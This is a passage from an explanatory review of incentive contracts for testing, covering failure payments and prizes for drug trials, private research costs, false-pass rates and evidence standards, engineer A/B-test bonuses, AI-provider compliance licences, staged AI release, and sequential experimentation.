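The result also depends on the firm's discount rate and how long it waits. Over six years, δ is 0.55 at a discount rate of 10.5% a year, but it falls below one half at rates above 12.2%. Ridley and colleagues cite an average corporate discount rate of 16%. At that rate, δ is 0.55 if the firm waits four years, but 0.41 if it waits six, in which case failure payments would never be worthwhile. At 16.5%, Ridley and colleagues find that a $400 million tuberculosis trial should get a $280 million grant instead.

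The assumed market profits may also be too high. The model implies that a successful tuberculosis drug would be worth about $11 billion to the firm at launch, but GSK doubted that the vaccine candidate M72/AS01E would earn back the cost of its remaining trials. A vaccine isn't a drug, and one company's judgment isn't conclusive. But if GSK was right, a failure payment alone wouldn't have persuaded it to continue. At lower market profits, the model's recommended terms also include a grant, which is closer to what the Gates Foundation and Wellcome did when they paid for the trial.

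Ridley and colleagues assume that the charity knows the cost of the trial and how much a careless firm would save. The 70% figure for α is also an assumption, and halving it would cut the malaria grant to $140 million and raise the prize to $3.5 billion. If the charity could learn each firm's chance of success, it would never need failure payments, because it could give each firm a grant that exactly covered its shortfall. For a hepatitis A drug known to have a 45% chance of success, a $110 million grant would be enough. It may therefore be worth paying an independent expert to review the early data before offering to pay for failures.

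### When the developer knows its own research costs

A developer may also know its own research costs better than the principal does. Yoder gives the example of Moderna's contract under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The government reimbursed the costs it could observe, but Moderna still resisted parts of the proposed trial design as too burdensome, which suggests that the company had other costs. Moderna had never run a Phase 3 trial, so the government couldn't estimate these costs from the company's record.

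In Yoder's model, the developer can run any test, and the cost depends on how informative the test is and on how much it costs the developer to produce evidence, which only the developer knows. Suppose a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the right decision is worth $4 million to the principal and the wrong one nothing. Suppose also that the price of evidence, k, in the entropy cost from earlier is $1 million for half of developers and $2 million for the rest. If the principal knew each developer's k, it would ask a low-cost developer for a test that leaves the principal 98% sure whether the product is dangerous, and a high-cost developer for one that leaves the principal 88% sure.

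The 88% test costs the high-cost developer $656,000, so the principal would have to pay at least that much for it. But a low-cost developer could claim to have high costs, run the same test for $328,000, and keep the difference. To stop this, the principal would have to leave every low-cost developer a rent of $328,000.

The principal can reduce the rent by asking the high-cost developer for a weaker test. The best contract does this by treating the high cost as if it were

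k_high + (share with low costs / share with high costs) × (k_high − k_low),

which is $3 million here. The results are:

| Developer | Certainty with known costs | Certainty the principal buys | Payment | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 98% | 98% | $784,000 | $181,000 |
| High cost | 88% | 79% | $362,000 | 0 |

The principal gains about $41,000 on average by weakening the high-cost developer's test. The weaker test makes its decisions worse, which costs it about $179,000 on average, but it saves about $220,000 in payments because the test is cheaper and the rent is smaller. However, a foreign regulator or a doctor who relies on the same evidence may be worse off. Yoder shows that the weaker test is less informative in Blackwell's sense, meaning that it is equivalent to a better test with noise added to the results. It is therefore no more useful for any decision and less useful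 for some.

Some of the rent may be useful, because it gives developers a reason to find cheaper research methods. Wang studies a developer that can make a hidden investment before it learns its costs. Suppose the investment raises its chance of having low costs from 10% to 50%. If having low costs earns it a rent of $181,000, the developer will invest up to $72,000 (0.4 × $181,000). If the investment costs $131,000, the rent has to be $328,000 for the developer to make it. The principal then has no reason to weaken the high-cost developer's test, so it buys the full 88% test. In Wang's model with two cost levels, the principal may still encourage too little investment but never too much, though with three levels it may encourage too much.

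### Paying for results when costs are private

The contract above works only if the principal can see the design of the test. A principal that can verify only the result has to offer every developer the same payment for the same strength of evidence. A developer might then choose a test that mixes results meant for different developers, such as one that gives either strong evidence of danger or weak evidence of safety.

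Yoder shows that with two states, such as dangerous and safe, this costs the principal nothing. In the example, it can pay $362,000 for any result that leaves it 79% sure, $784,000 for any result that leaves it 98% sure, and nothing for other results. The low-cost developer nets $181,000 from either kind of paid result, so it gains nothing by mixing them. The high-cost developer breaks even on the weaker results and loses $422,000 on the stronger ones. If the principal adds $10,000 to the larger payment, the low-cost developer strictly prefers the strong test, while the high-cost developer still avoids it.

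The payments reimburse evidence at the high-cost rate up to 79% certainty and at the low-cost rate beyond that. When the two states aren't equally likely, the principal must also add an amount that is affine in the posterior. Each developer receives the same average payment as if the principal had paid for the design of the test.

A contract on results works only if the principal wants more informative tests from developers with lower costs. It can never achieve the reverse, because stronger evidence always costs a high-cost developer more than a low-cost one. With two states, the principal always wants the more informative tests from lower-cost developers, so the condition is met.

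Yoder applies the result to lawyers who take a share of any settlement. If stronger evidence always leads to a larger settlement, a fee based on the settlement effectively pays the lawyer for the strength of the evidence. The client can then do as well by setting such a fee as by specifying how the lawyer should investigate. The fee may have to rise unevenly with the settlement, though, so a fixed percentage isn't always enough.

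### More than two possibilities

Many tests have to distinguish more than two possibilities, such as which of several side effects a vaccine causes. *Contracting with heterogeneous researchers* (Wang, 2025) extends Yoder's analysis to these cases. The principal still buys more expensive tests from developers with lower costs, but those tests may not be more informative for every decision.

With two states, stronger evidence can only move the posterior towards one end of a line or the other. When there are three states, each posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Cheaper evidence moves the posteriors closer to the corners, but it can also shift them sideways. In an example in Wang's 2023 preprint, the two kinds of developer have costs of 2 and 2.25, and each test has three possible results. Two of the posteriors from the high-cost developer's test lie outside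 the triangle formed by those from the low-cost developer's test, so the low-cost developer's test is worse for some decisions.

Paying for results can still work, but only under a condition that Wang calls strong c-monotonicity. It applies to tests that have as many possible results as there are states. With two kinds of developer, the principal can check it in three steps:

1. Calculate the cost of each result of the high-cost developer's test, using the same price of evidence for both developers.
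2. Draw a flat plane through these costs, above the triangle of posteriors.
3. Check that each result of the low-cost developer's test costs at least as much as the height of the plane at that point.

If a result's cost is below the plane, the high-cost developer can gain by aiming for it, because the payment that attracts the low-cost developer is more than enough for both. With two states, the plane is a straight line through two points on a convex cost curve. The curve is above this line only outside the two points, so the condition means only that the low-cost developer's results must be more extreme, as in Yoder's model. With more than two kinds of developer, the principal compares the costs with a weighted average of several planes.

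Wang's three-state example meets the condition, so the principal loses nothing by paying for results there, even though the low-cost test isn't more informative for every decision. The condition also often holds when all of a test's results cost the same to produce.

If the condition fails, the principal can ask the developer to state its costs first. The developer then gets a fixed sum if the agreed test could have produced the reported result. Otherwise, it gets a much lower payment, or possibly a penalty. As long as the agreed results can average to the prior in only one way, the developer can't save money by using a cheaper test that produces only some of them. Wang suggests that this is one reason grant applicants have to submit a budget along with their research plan.

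### How bad selection shows

The principal can't see p, but it can see how many developers sign and how many succeed. The table uses the earlier example of a trial that costs 40 and earns 120 if it succeeds, for 100 firms whose chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100%. In the rows marked "free", a careless trial costs nothing and always fails. In the other row with an offer, a careless trial costs enough to deter firms from running one.

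| Offer | Firms that sign | Careful trials | Successes | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Failure payment of 5.7 | 70 | 70 | 45.5 | 140 |
| Failure payment of 5.7, carelessness free | 100 | 65 | 43.9 | 321 |
| Grant of 4, carelessness free | 100 | 67 | 44.4 | 400 |
| Prize of 13.3, carelessness free | 70 | 70 | 45.5 | 607 |

If every firm signs and only 44% succeed, instead of 65%, the offer is probably attracting hopeless products, and the principal should lower the failure payment or replace it with a prize. In the third row, the failure payment even reduces the number of careful trials. Firms with a 33% to 35% chance of success would have tested without help, but now they earn more by neglecting the trial and collecting the payment.

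A low success rate could also mean that firms with good products are working carelessly. A jump in the number of firms signing after the principal raises the payment suggests selection, especially if the new firms have weaker early data. The principal can check this by comparing the early data of firms that signed before and after the increase.

Windfalls are harder to notice because the trials are genuine and most of them succeed. In the second row, 67 of the 70 firms that sign would have run the trial anyway. The principal can detect windfalls only by comparing the number of trials with the number that would have run without the offer, for example by introducing the payment for some diseases before others.

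If the principal offers a menu, it should also look at the results for each option. Take the earlier menu with a prize and a failure payment of 2.5. If developers' chances of success are spread evenly, nine in ten of those who choose the prize succeed, and nine in ten of those who choose the failure payment fail. The principal is then paying for results it could have predicted from the developer's choice of contract.

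When research costs are private, it is a warning sign if almost no developers deliver the stronger evidence. In the example with two research costs, half of the results should leave the principal 98% sure. If nearly all of them leave it only 79% sure, either fewer developers have low costs than the principal thought, or the extra payment for strong evidence is too small. The principal can raise that payment slightly to find out which. If low-cost developers only slightly preferred the weaker test, many of them will switch to the stronger one.

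## Allowing for products that pass by luck

In the last section, an ineffective drug always failed its trial, so it never earned the success bonus. In a real trial, an ineffective drug can look effective if the patients who took it happened to recover faster, and the developer then collects the bonus.

### What a worthless product earns

Let q be the false-pass rate, the chance that a worthless product passes the test. It works like the chance that careless work succeeds, which had the same symbol earlier. A developer that knows its product is worthless gains from testing it if

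qs + (1 − q)f > c,

where s includes anything the developer earns by selling a product that has passed. If failure pays nothing, the developer tests whenever the reward times the false-pass rate exceeds the cost.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a firm with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If an approved drug earns $1 billion, the firm expects to earn $50 million, a $40 million profit after paying for the trial. If firms then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs don't work.

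In the $1 billion case, cutting the reward below $200 million, cutting the false-pass rate below 1%, or raising the firm's own cost above $50 million would keep the worthless drugs out. A failure penalty of just over $42 million would also keep them out, since an ineffective drug fails 95% of the time. With that penalty, a firm with an effective drug would still expect to gain about $780 million.

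A failure payment has the opposite effect. In the $100 million case, paying just over $5.3 million for a failed trial is enough to make testing a worthless drug profitable.

Grants matter too, because they reduce c, the part of the cost that the developer bears. Ridley and colleagues' malaria contract pays a grant of $280 million towards a $400 million trial, which leaves the firm to pay $120 million. It also pays a prize of $2,083 million, which the firm values at about $1,146 million because it has to wait six years. A firm with a worthless drug would gain from running an honest trial if the false-pass rate were above 120/1,146, or about 10%. Without the grant, the rate would have to be above 35%.

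### Adding a share of the long-run value

A principal that can observe how a product performs after launch can make the developer bear some of the losses from bad luck. Liu and colleagues study this for a software engineer whose features go through A/B tests.

In their model, a feature has one of two values to the company, and nobody knows which. Everyone knows the default value and how likely it is. Only the engineer knows the alternative value, which may be good or bad. The test measures the true value with a normally distributed error, and the company launches the feature if the measurement is above a fixed threshold. At the usual 5% significance level, a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time.

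The engineer's only decision is whether to run the test. As before, the pay after a launch is a bonus plus a share of the feature's long-run value, with a cap on what the company can charge if the feature does harm. The engineer gets nothing if the feature isn't launched.

The company doesn't know which alternative values are likely, so it can't calculate the average profit from a contract. Liu and colleagues instead compare the contract's profit with what the company would earn if it knew the alternative value. It would then pay the engineer just enough to run each worthwhile test and keep the rest of the gain. A contract guarantees 60%, for example, if the company earns at least 60% of that amount whatever the alternative value is.

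To guarantee any fraction above zero, the contract must get the engineer to run a test exactly when the expected value of launching covers the total cost of testing. The company gains nothing if the engineer skips a worthwhile test, and it bears the loss if the engineer runs a wasteful one, because the engineer can refuse any test that they expect to lose money on.

### Why capping the losses causes trouble

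Without a cap, the company can give the engineer a share of the value equal to the engineer's share of the cost. Suppose a test costs the engineer $1,000 and the company $3,000. With a 25% share of the value, the engineer gets a quarter of any net gain and bears a quarter of any net loss, so the engineer runs only worthwhile tests and the company keeps 75% of the gain.

Now take a feature that is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it is worth 20 and passes 80% of the time. If it is bad, it loses 200 and passes 5% of the time. The test leads to an average value of

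0.5 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 200 = 3,

which is less than its cost of 4. Without a cap, the engineer expects to receive 0.75 for work that costs 1, and refuses. If the company can charge at most 10, a bad launch costs the engineer 10 instead of 50. The engineer then expects 1.75 and runs the test, and the company loses 1.75 on average.

The cap does this damage only because the test is sometimes wrong. With a perfect test, no harmful feature would launch, so there would be no losses to share.

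### When to use a bonus, a share or both

The best contract depends first on the default value. If that value is too low to justify a test by itself, the company can always guarantee itself something, and the cap doesn't affect the choice of contract. When the default is a feature with no effect, the best contract is a launch bonus with no share. Liu and colleagues consider this default realistic in many settings, citing Berman and Van den Bulte's research on A/B tests.

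In their numerical illustrations, the alternative value has a 60% chance of being true and a test costs 0.75 in total. If the engineer bears 0.5 of this and the default value is zero, the formulas give a guarantee to the company of 62% of the possible gain with a bonus of 1.30, but only 33% with a proportional share.

A bonus rewards lucky passes, but not enough for an engineer to profit from testing a feature that certainly has no effect. A bonus of 1.30 only just covers the engineer's cost of 0.5 for the weakest feature worth testing, which passes 39% of the time. A feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time and earns the engineer 0.03 on average. The bonus also limits what the engineer can earn from a very good feature, while a share keeps growing with the feature's value.

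A share alone can be best when the default value is higher, but in the illustrations this happens only in a narrow range just below the value at which the default would justify the test.

When the default value is high enough to justify a test even if the alternative value is zero, the test is worth running if the alternative is good or very bad, but not always if it is mildly bad. A slightly harmful feature is more likely to pass than a disastrous one, which almost never does. With a default of 2.4, for example, the test is wasteful only if the alternative is between about −0.44 and −0.23.

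The contract has to make the engineer indifferent at both ends of this range, so at most one contract can work. Which one it is depends on the cap:

| Most the company can charge for a harmful launch | Contract that gets exactly the worthwhile tests |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | None |
| Between 0.14 and 0.29 | A bonus and a reduced share |
| 0.29 or more | A share of two thirds, the same as the engineer's share of the cost |

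In the middle row, the engineer bears a smaller share of each loss, so it takes a larger loss to reach the cap. The bonus makes up for the engineer's lost pay.

Liu and colleagues show that with these costs and a cap of 0.2 or 0.3, the company can lose money on some worthwhile tests even when the right tests are run. At 0.2, it pays the bonus even on harmful launches, and at 0.3, it bears all the harm beyond the cap. The best guarantee is therefore zero in both cases. The guarantee rises towards 100% as the engineer's part of the cost shrinks, provided the cap isn't in the lowest range. A company can reduce that part by making tests easier to run.

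The guarantees of zero are less bad than they sound, because the most wasteful test in this illustration loses only about 0.0001 on average, or 1/7,000 of its cost. A guarantee stated as a fraction counts a tiny gain as much as a large one.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by applying the guarantee only to tests whose expected gain exceeds some minimum, while still requiring that the company never expects to lose on a test. When this allows a positive guarantee, the best contract always includes a bonus, and if the minimum is high enough, it includes only a bonus. In the same illustration, a bonus of 0.64 guarantees the company about 96% of the gain from every test expected to gain at least 1.13. However, the engineer then skips tests with smaller expected gains, including some just below 1.13.

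### When the engineer knows more than one number

The engineer may know about many possible values instead of a single alternative. Suppose the company knows only that the chance of harm is at most 60%. Liu and colleagues prove that no combination of a bonus and a share can then guarantee a positive fraction of every gain. A positive fraction is possible if the guarantee covers only tests whose gain exceeds a high enough minimum, and the best contract then needs both a bonus and a share.

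A bonus alone fails here because a very promising feature may pass less often than a useless one. Suppose a feature has a 40% chance of no effect, a 59% chance of serious harm and a 1% chance of being worth 1,000. It passes about 2% of the time. Features with no effect pass 2.5% of the time, so the bonus must be below 0.5/0.025 = 20 to keep the engineer from testing them. The engineer then expects less than 0.4 from the promising feature and doesn't test it, although the test would have gained more than 9 on average. A 5% share would give the engineer about 0.5 on average for this feature, enough to cover the cost.

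The minimum gain needn't be large. In this illustration, any minimum above 0.0019 is enough for a mixed contract to guarantee at least a third of the gain, by the formula in Liu and colleagues' proof.

This figure is so small because the model assumes normal errors, which make it almost impossible for a disastrous feature to pass. If a software bug let one feature in 100 through regardless of its value, a feature with a 60% chance of losing 100 would lose the company 0.6 on average. With a cap of 0.3, the engineer would lose only 0.002 on average. A company that relies on the share to prevent disasters should therefore check how often its tests go wrong for reasons other than sampling error.

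A more complicated contract would gain little. Liu and colleagues compared the best bonus and share with the best contract of any kind in which pay never falls as the feature's value rises. Switching to the latter raised the guarantee only from 54.6% to 55.2% with a default value of 1.8, and didn't raise it at all with a default of zero.

### Making the test stricter instead

A regulator often can't change what a developer earns from a successful product, but it can change the standard of evidence. Bates and colleagues treat approval as a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the evidence. They call such a contract incentive-aligned if, for any developer with an ineffective product, the licence is worth no more on average than the trial costs.

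They show that a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of products gets the best worst-case result if and only if its contract is incentive-aligned. If ineffective products are profitable to test and common enough, they outweigh the benefits of the effective ones.

A developer can be thought of as betting the cost of the trial on its product. A fair way to settle this bet uses the likelihood ratio, here for an effective drug against an ineffective one. In the example with the $10 million trial, this is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for a pass and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 for a failure. The regulator could therefore license the firm to earn $160 million after a pass and $2.1 million after a failure. A firm with an ineffective drug then expects

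0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 2.1 = $10 million,

which only returns its stake. A firm with an effective drug expects $128 million. Statisticians call a score an e-value if it is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective. Every incentive-aligned licence is an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial.

If the firm can choose among all such licences, it will prefer one that pays as much as possible after strong evidence and nothing otherwise. With the same test, a licence to earn $200 million after a pass and nothing after a failure is also worth $10 million to a firm with an ineffective drug, but $160 million to one with an effective drug. When the most the product could earn is R, the firm's best choice amounts to an ordinary pass-or-fail test with a false-pass rate of

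c/R.

For a $10 million trial, this is 10% if the drug could earn $100 million and 1% if it could earn $1 billion. A fixed 5% standard is too strict in the first case and too lax in the second.

Stricter tests also reject more good products. In Bates and colleagues' example, an effective drug raises the average test score by one standard deviation. With a false-pass rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of ineffective drugs pass, the regulator approves 26% of effective drugs. If the market is worth five times the cost of the trial, the regulator can raise the rate to 20% and approve 56% of effective drugs. If the market is worth 50 times the cost, it has to lower the rate to 2% and approves only 15%.

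### Would it pay to test a placebo?

Bates and colleagues apply this to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using three simplified versions of its standards. The standard version requires two successful trials, the modernized version requires one trial with stronger evidence, and the accelerated version requires one success in two trials. The table shows what a firm would gain on average by testing a placebo if the trials cost $50 million in total.

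| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approved drug earns $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Modernized | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Accelerated | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial standard therefore deters developers from testing placebos, except for the most profitable drugs. Others have proposed much looser standards for some diseases, with false-pass rates of up to 30%, to get treatments to patients sooner. Bates and colleagues warn that the analysis behind these proposals leaves out the additional worthless drugs that developers would submit under looser standards.

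The accelerated row is an extreme case, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. The FDA rarely approves a drug on such weak evidence, though it did so for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. They also chose a cost at the low end of published estimates, $50 million, because a firm hoping for a lucky pass would run small, cheap trials. At $291 million, another estimate they cite, a placebo would have to earn about $5.9 billion to be worth testing under the accelerated standard. The calculation also assumes that a placebo would sell as well as a real drug, which is doubtful if doctors can see that it doesn't work.

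### Letting developers choose how strict the test is

A false-pass rate of c/R deters developers that know their product is worthless. Most developers are less certain, and the principal doesn't know how likely their products are to work. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) lets the principal offer a menu of tests, each with its own standard, entry cost and reward.

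Suppose a lenient test passes 5% of ineffective products and 80% of effective ones, while a strict test passes 0.5% and 50%. The developer receives 100 for passing either test. The lenient test costs the developer 27.25 and the strict one costs 10.

| Chance that the product works | Gain from the lenient test | Gain from the strict test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −14.75 | −4.55 | stays out |
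| 30% | 0.25 | 5.35 | strict test |
| 80% | 37.75 | 30.10 | lenient test |

Developers whose products have a better than even chance of working choose the lenient test because they are more confident of earning back its higher cost. Those whose products have between about a 19% and a 50% chance choose the strict test. Among products with a 30% chance of working, 2.3% of those that pass the strict test are duds, compared with 12.7% of those that pass the lenient test. The principal wants a stricter standard for these weaker products and can identify them from the developers' choice of test.

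Shi and colleagues prove that a principal free to set all the terms can separate developers by their odds and give each developer the standard the principal would have chosen had it known those odds. The principal can make the extra expense over a single contract as small as it likes. Like the earlier menus of reports, this scheme works as a proper scoring rule.

However, a very cheap menu probably gives developers very little reason to choose correctly. A developer that slightly misjudges its odds could pick the wrong test and lose almost nothing. The principal also has less freedom if the market sets the reward. Shi and colleagues find that the statistical test then limits which developers the principal can tell apart and how much that costs.

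### Making AI providers bet on compliance

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting approach to AI providers whose models a regulator can test but not inspect. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which limits the price it can charge based on how its model performs on test data. Under the ideal scheme, a provider can expect to earn more than the fee if and only if it is compliant.

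Such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary. Many ordinary rules do not meet the condition on mixtures. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. Model A is 95% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second, and model B is the reverse, so both break the rule. If a provider tosses a coin to choose between them for each query, its accuracy is 82.5% for both groups, so it complies.

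No licence can admit the mixing provider and keep out both of the others. The average value of any licence to the mixing provider is halfway between its values to providers of A and B, so if neither of them can recover the fee, the mixing provider can't either.

Checklists usually have this problem because a model that fails any item is non-compliant. The regulator can ban the mixtures too, but then it rejects some providers that meet every item on the list. Alternatively, it can set a minimum for an average, such as average accuracy across both groups. A rule of this kind always satisfies the condition. In the example, both models and the mixture average 82.5% if the groups count equally, so they would all pass or all fail. But an average lets a provider offset poor results in one group with good results in another, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

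Singh and colleagues tested a scheme with a fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250 on two models that classify pictures of birds. The first relied heavily on the background, because most of the waterbirds in its training pictures were on water, and the second relied on it less. As evidence accumulated, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first model's never recovered the fee. But the regulator had defined non-compliance using the first model, which made the two easier to tell apart. The experiment also didn't involve real firms deciding whether to pay the fee.

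### Charging for the harm after release

A regulator could instead release a product and charge the developer for any harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) points out that developers with limited liability ignore any damage beyond the most they can be made to pay.

Suppose a product would earn the developer $500 million but has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which averages out to $1 billion. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm won't release the product. But if the developer can pay at most $2 billion, its expected payment is only $200 million, so it will release the product.

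A charge of $1 billion before release would solve this problem if the developer could pay it. But in general, the right charge depends on what the developer believes about the harm, and the developer can lower the charge by pretending to be pessimistic.

A later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), emphasizes these beliefs. Even a developer that could pay for all the harm might think the harm has only a 2% chance of happening. It would again expect to pay $200 million and would release the product.

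The 2025 version therefore recommends a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it allows a release to a limited number of users, looks at the results, then either approves the product for everyone or has it withdrawn.

The limit on users is needed because the trial itself can harm people, including those who don't use the product. Suppose a trial with n users has a √(n/10,000) chance of producing information, so 10,000 users guarantee it. If the information is worth as much to society as sparing 5,000 people from the trial, the best trial has 625 users and a 25% chance of producing it. A developer that ignores most of the harm might value the information as much as sparing 10,000 people, and would choose 2,500 users.

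A tax on each user can't correct this precisely, because developers with different beliefs would respond to the same tax with trials of different sizes. A limit of 625 works for all of them, since they all want a trial at least that large. The two-stage policy therefore achieves the best possible outcome in this model.

That result assumes the product already exists. In the 2023 version, the developer also chooses how innovative to make it, and testing followed by approval doesn't guarantee the best choice. Both versions assume that everyone sees the trial results. If a developer could hide them, the policy would also need the reporting rules discussed earlier.

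### What the principal has to know

The approaches rely on different kinds of information, and a principal is unlikely to have all of them.

| Approach | What the principal must know | What it doesn't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and value share (Liu and colleagues) | The default value and its probability, the size of test errors, both sides' costs and, if it pays a share, the product's long-run value | The alternative value |
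| Stricter test (Bates and colleagues) | The cost of the trial, the most the product could earn and how often the test passes an ineffective product | The developer's odds and how common ineffective products are |
| Menu of tests (Shi and colleagues) | How often each test passes effective and ineffective products, and the developer's costs and rewards | Each developer's odds and how common they are |
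| Betting on compliance (Singh and colleagues) | Which test results count as non-compliant, the entry fee and the most a provider can earn | How the model works inside |
| Limited release, then approval (Guerreiro and colleagues) | The product's benefits, the expected harm and how quickly a trial reveals it | What the developer believes about the harm |

A regulator that sets the standard of evidence will probably find it hardest to estimate what an approved product will earn. If it expects a drug to earn $10 billion and the trials cost $50 million, it can allow a false-pass rate of 0.5%. If the drug turns out to be worth $100 billion, a developer who tests a placebo under the same standard would make an average profit of $450 million. Basing the standard on the higher figure would prevent this, but the false-pass rate would have to be 0.05%, and more of the effective drugs would fail unless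 the trials were larger.

A company that pays its own engineers can determine this number more easily because it sets the bonus itself. But it may lack a reliable measure of a feature's long-run value. It doesn't need one if the default is a feature with no effect and the engineer knows of only one alternative value, since the best contract is then a bonus alone.

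## Paying for a series of tests

A developer whose first test fails can often try again. Each failure makes the project look less promising, but only if the developer actually worked on it, which the principal can't observe. The developer can also skip a test today and run it later.

### Why the developer waits

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or hopeless. A careful test costs 1 and succeeds half the time if the project is good. A careless test costs nothing but never succeeds, and no test of a hopeless project succeeds. If a test succeeds, everyone sees it and the project ends. The principal will pay for up to three tests, one per period, and can't charge the developer anything.

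Of 100 such projects, 50 are good and 25 succeed at the first test. That leaves 75, of which 25 are good, so confidence that a remaining project is good falls from 50% to 33%. Another 12.5 succeed at the second test, and confidence falls to 20%.

| Test | Chance that the project is good | Chance of success | Bonus that covers the cost of this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| Second | 33% | 16.7% | 6 |
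| Third | 20% | 10% | 10 |

If the principal offers bonuses of 4, 6 and 10 in turn, a developer that works in every period only breaks even, while one that does nothing until the third period still has a 25% chance of success and expects to earn 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5. The principal raised the bonus to make up for two failures, but this developer has not run any tests, so it is as confident as it was at the start.

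The principal can find the right bonuses by working backwards. The third bonus has to be 10. Call the second bonus b. In the second period, a developer that has worked so far can test now for an average gain of b/6 − 1 and then break even on the third test, or it can skip the second period and gain an average of 10/6 − 1 by testing in the third. So b must be at least 10, and by the same reasoning so must the first bonus. If the developer values later money less, the early bonuses can be a little lower. When a payment next period is worth 90% of the same payment now, each of the first two bonuses is a tenth of its figure in the table plus nine tenths of the next period's bonus, so the three bonuses are 9.04, 9.6 and 10.

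This makes long series expensive. Without discounting, the average payment is 1 for one test, 2.25 for up to two and 4.38 for up to three. The third test adds only 6.25 percentage points to the chance of success. It covers its own cost if a success is worth at least 10, but the principal gains from buying it only if a success is worth at least 34. If a success is worth 20, four tests are worth running, but the principal buys two.

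### Tolerating early failure

The developer may also have a choice of methods. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) finds that the best scheme for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 20% chance of being reliable, which means it always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails. There are two periods, each attempt costs the developer 1, and the principal sees the results but not the method. Trying the new method lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points now and raises it by an average of 10 points in each later period, so it is worthwhile if the principal will use what it learns in more than three later periods.

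A bonus of 2 for every success won't get the developer to try the new method, because the developer breaks even with the familiar method and loses 0.4 on average with the new one. Suppose the principal instead pays nothing for an early success alone, 6 for successes in both periods and 2 for a success that follows a failure. The developer then earns zero on average from the new method, the familiar method or doing nothing at first.

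The principal can't break this tie just by raising the payment of 6 for two successes, because two successes in a row are more likely with the familiar method (25%) than with the new one (20%). Paying for early failure helps, since the new method fails the first time in 80% of cases and the familiar one in 50%. But a developer that does nothing always fails and would collect this payment too, so the payment for two successes also has to rise. With 0.1 for an early failure and 6.2 for two successes, the developer earns 0.12 by trying the new method and 0.10 by using the familiar one or doing nothing.

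Manso also considers job security, timely feedback and commitment to a long-term pay plan essential. The example suggests that dismissal after a bad start would mostly affect developers that tried something new, and that a developer can't decide whether to switch back if it doesn't learn its first result in time. For managers, Manso suggests stock options that take years to vest, repricing of options that have lost their value, and golden parachutes (payments on leaving). Laboratory experiments, described in the next section, have since tested this theory.

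### When developers differ in ability

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a developer that knows its own ability, meaning how often it succeeds when the project is good. Neither side knows whether the project is good, and there is no limit on how much the developer can be made to pay.

Greater ability doesn't always justify more tests. A more able developer is more likely to succeed in each test, but its failures are also stronger evidence against the project. In the earlier example, with a success worth 20, a developer that succeeds half the time on good projects should stop after four failures, while one that succeeds 60% of the time should stop after three.

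Now suppose a success is worth 11 and that, on good projects, high-ability developers succeed half the time and low-ability developers a quarter of the time. The efficient number of tests is then three for high-ability developers and two for low-ability ones. If the principal knew each developer's ability, it could sell the project for its expected value after testing costs, which is 2.44 for high ability and 0.53 for low. If it could see the work instead, it could pay 1 per test. In either case it would get the efficient number of tests and keep the whole gain.

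When both effort and ability are hidden, a high-ability developer can take the terms meant for the other kind. To get two tests from a low-ability developer, the principal needs a bonus of 9.33, from which it can recover an entry fee of 0.17. A high-ability developer would earn 1.58 under those terms. If the low-ability contract allows only one test, the bonus falls to 8 and a high-ability developer would earn 1. The second test gains 0.16 per low-ability developer but adds 0.58 to the rent of every high-ability one. If a quarter of developers have high ability, it isn't worth buying, and the principal offers this menu:

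| Meant for | Entry fee | Success bonus | Tests allowed | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | 1.44 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Low ability | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Low-ability developers stop too early because this lowers the rent of high-ability developers, just as high-cost developers ran weaker tests in the earlier case to lower the rent of low-cost ones. Halac and colleagues show that the high-ability developer always runs the efficient number of tests and the low-ability one never runs too many. A better pool of developers can produce fewer successes. If 20% of developers in the example have high ability, the principal keeps the second test and 26% of projects succeed. If 25% do, the principal drops that test and the success rate falls to 20%.

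The distortion depends on learning about the project from failed tests. If everyone knew the project was good, another test would be worth as much after ten failures as at the start, and a principal that hired low-ability developers at all would let them test for as long as was efficient.

### Bonuses or penalties over time

As with a single test, bonuses and penalties are interchangeable. Halac and colleagues prove that any contract in their model has an equivalent that uses only bonuses or only penalties, along with a payment at the start. In the first example, without discounting, the developer could pay 2 at the start and receive 10 for a success, or receive 8 at the start and pay back 10 if all three tests fail.

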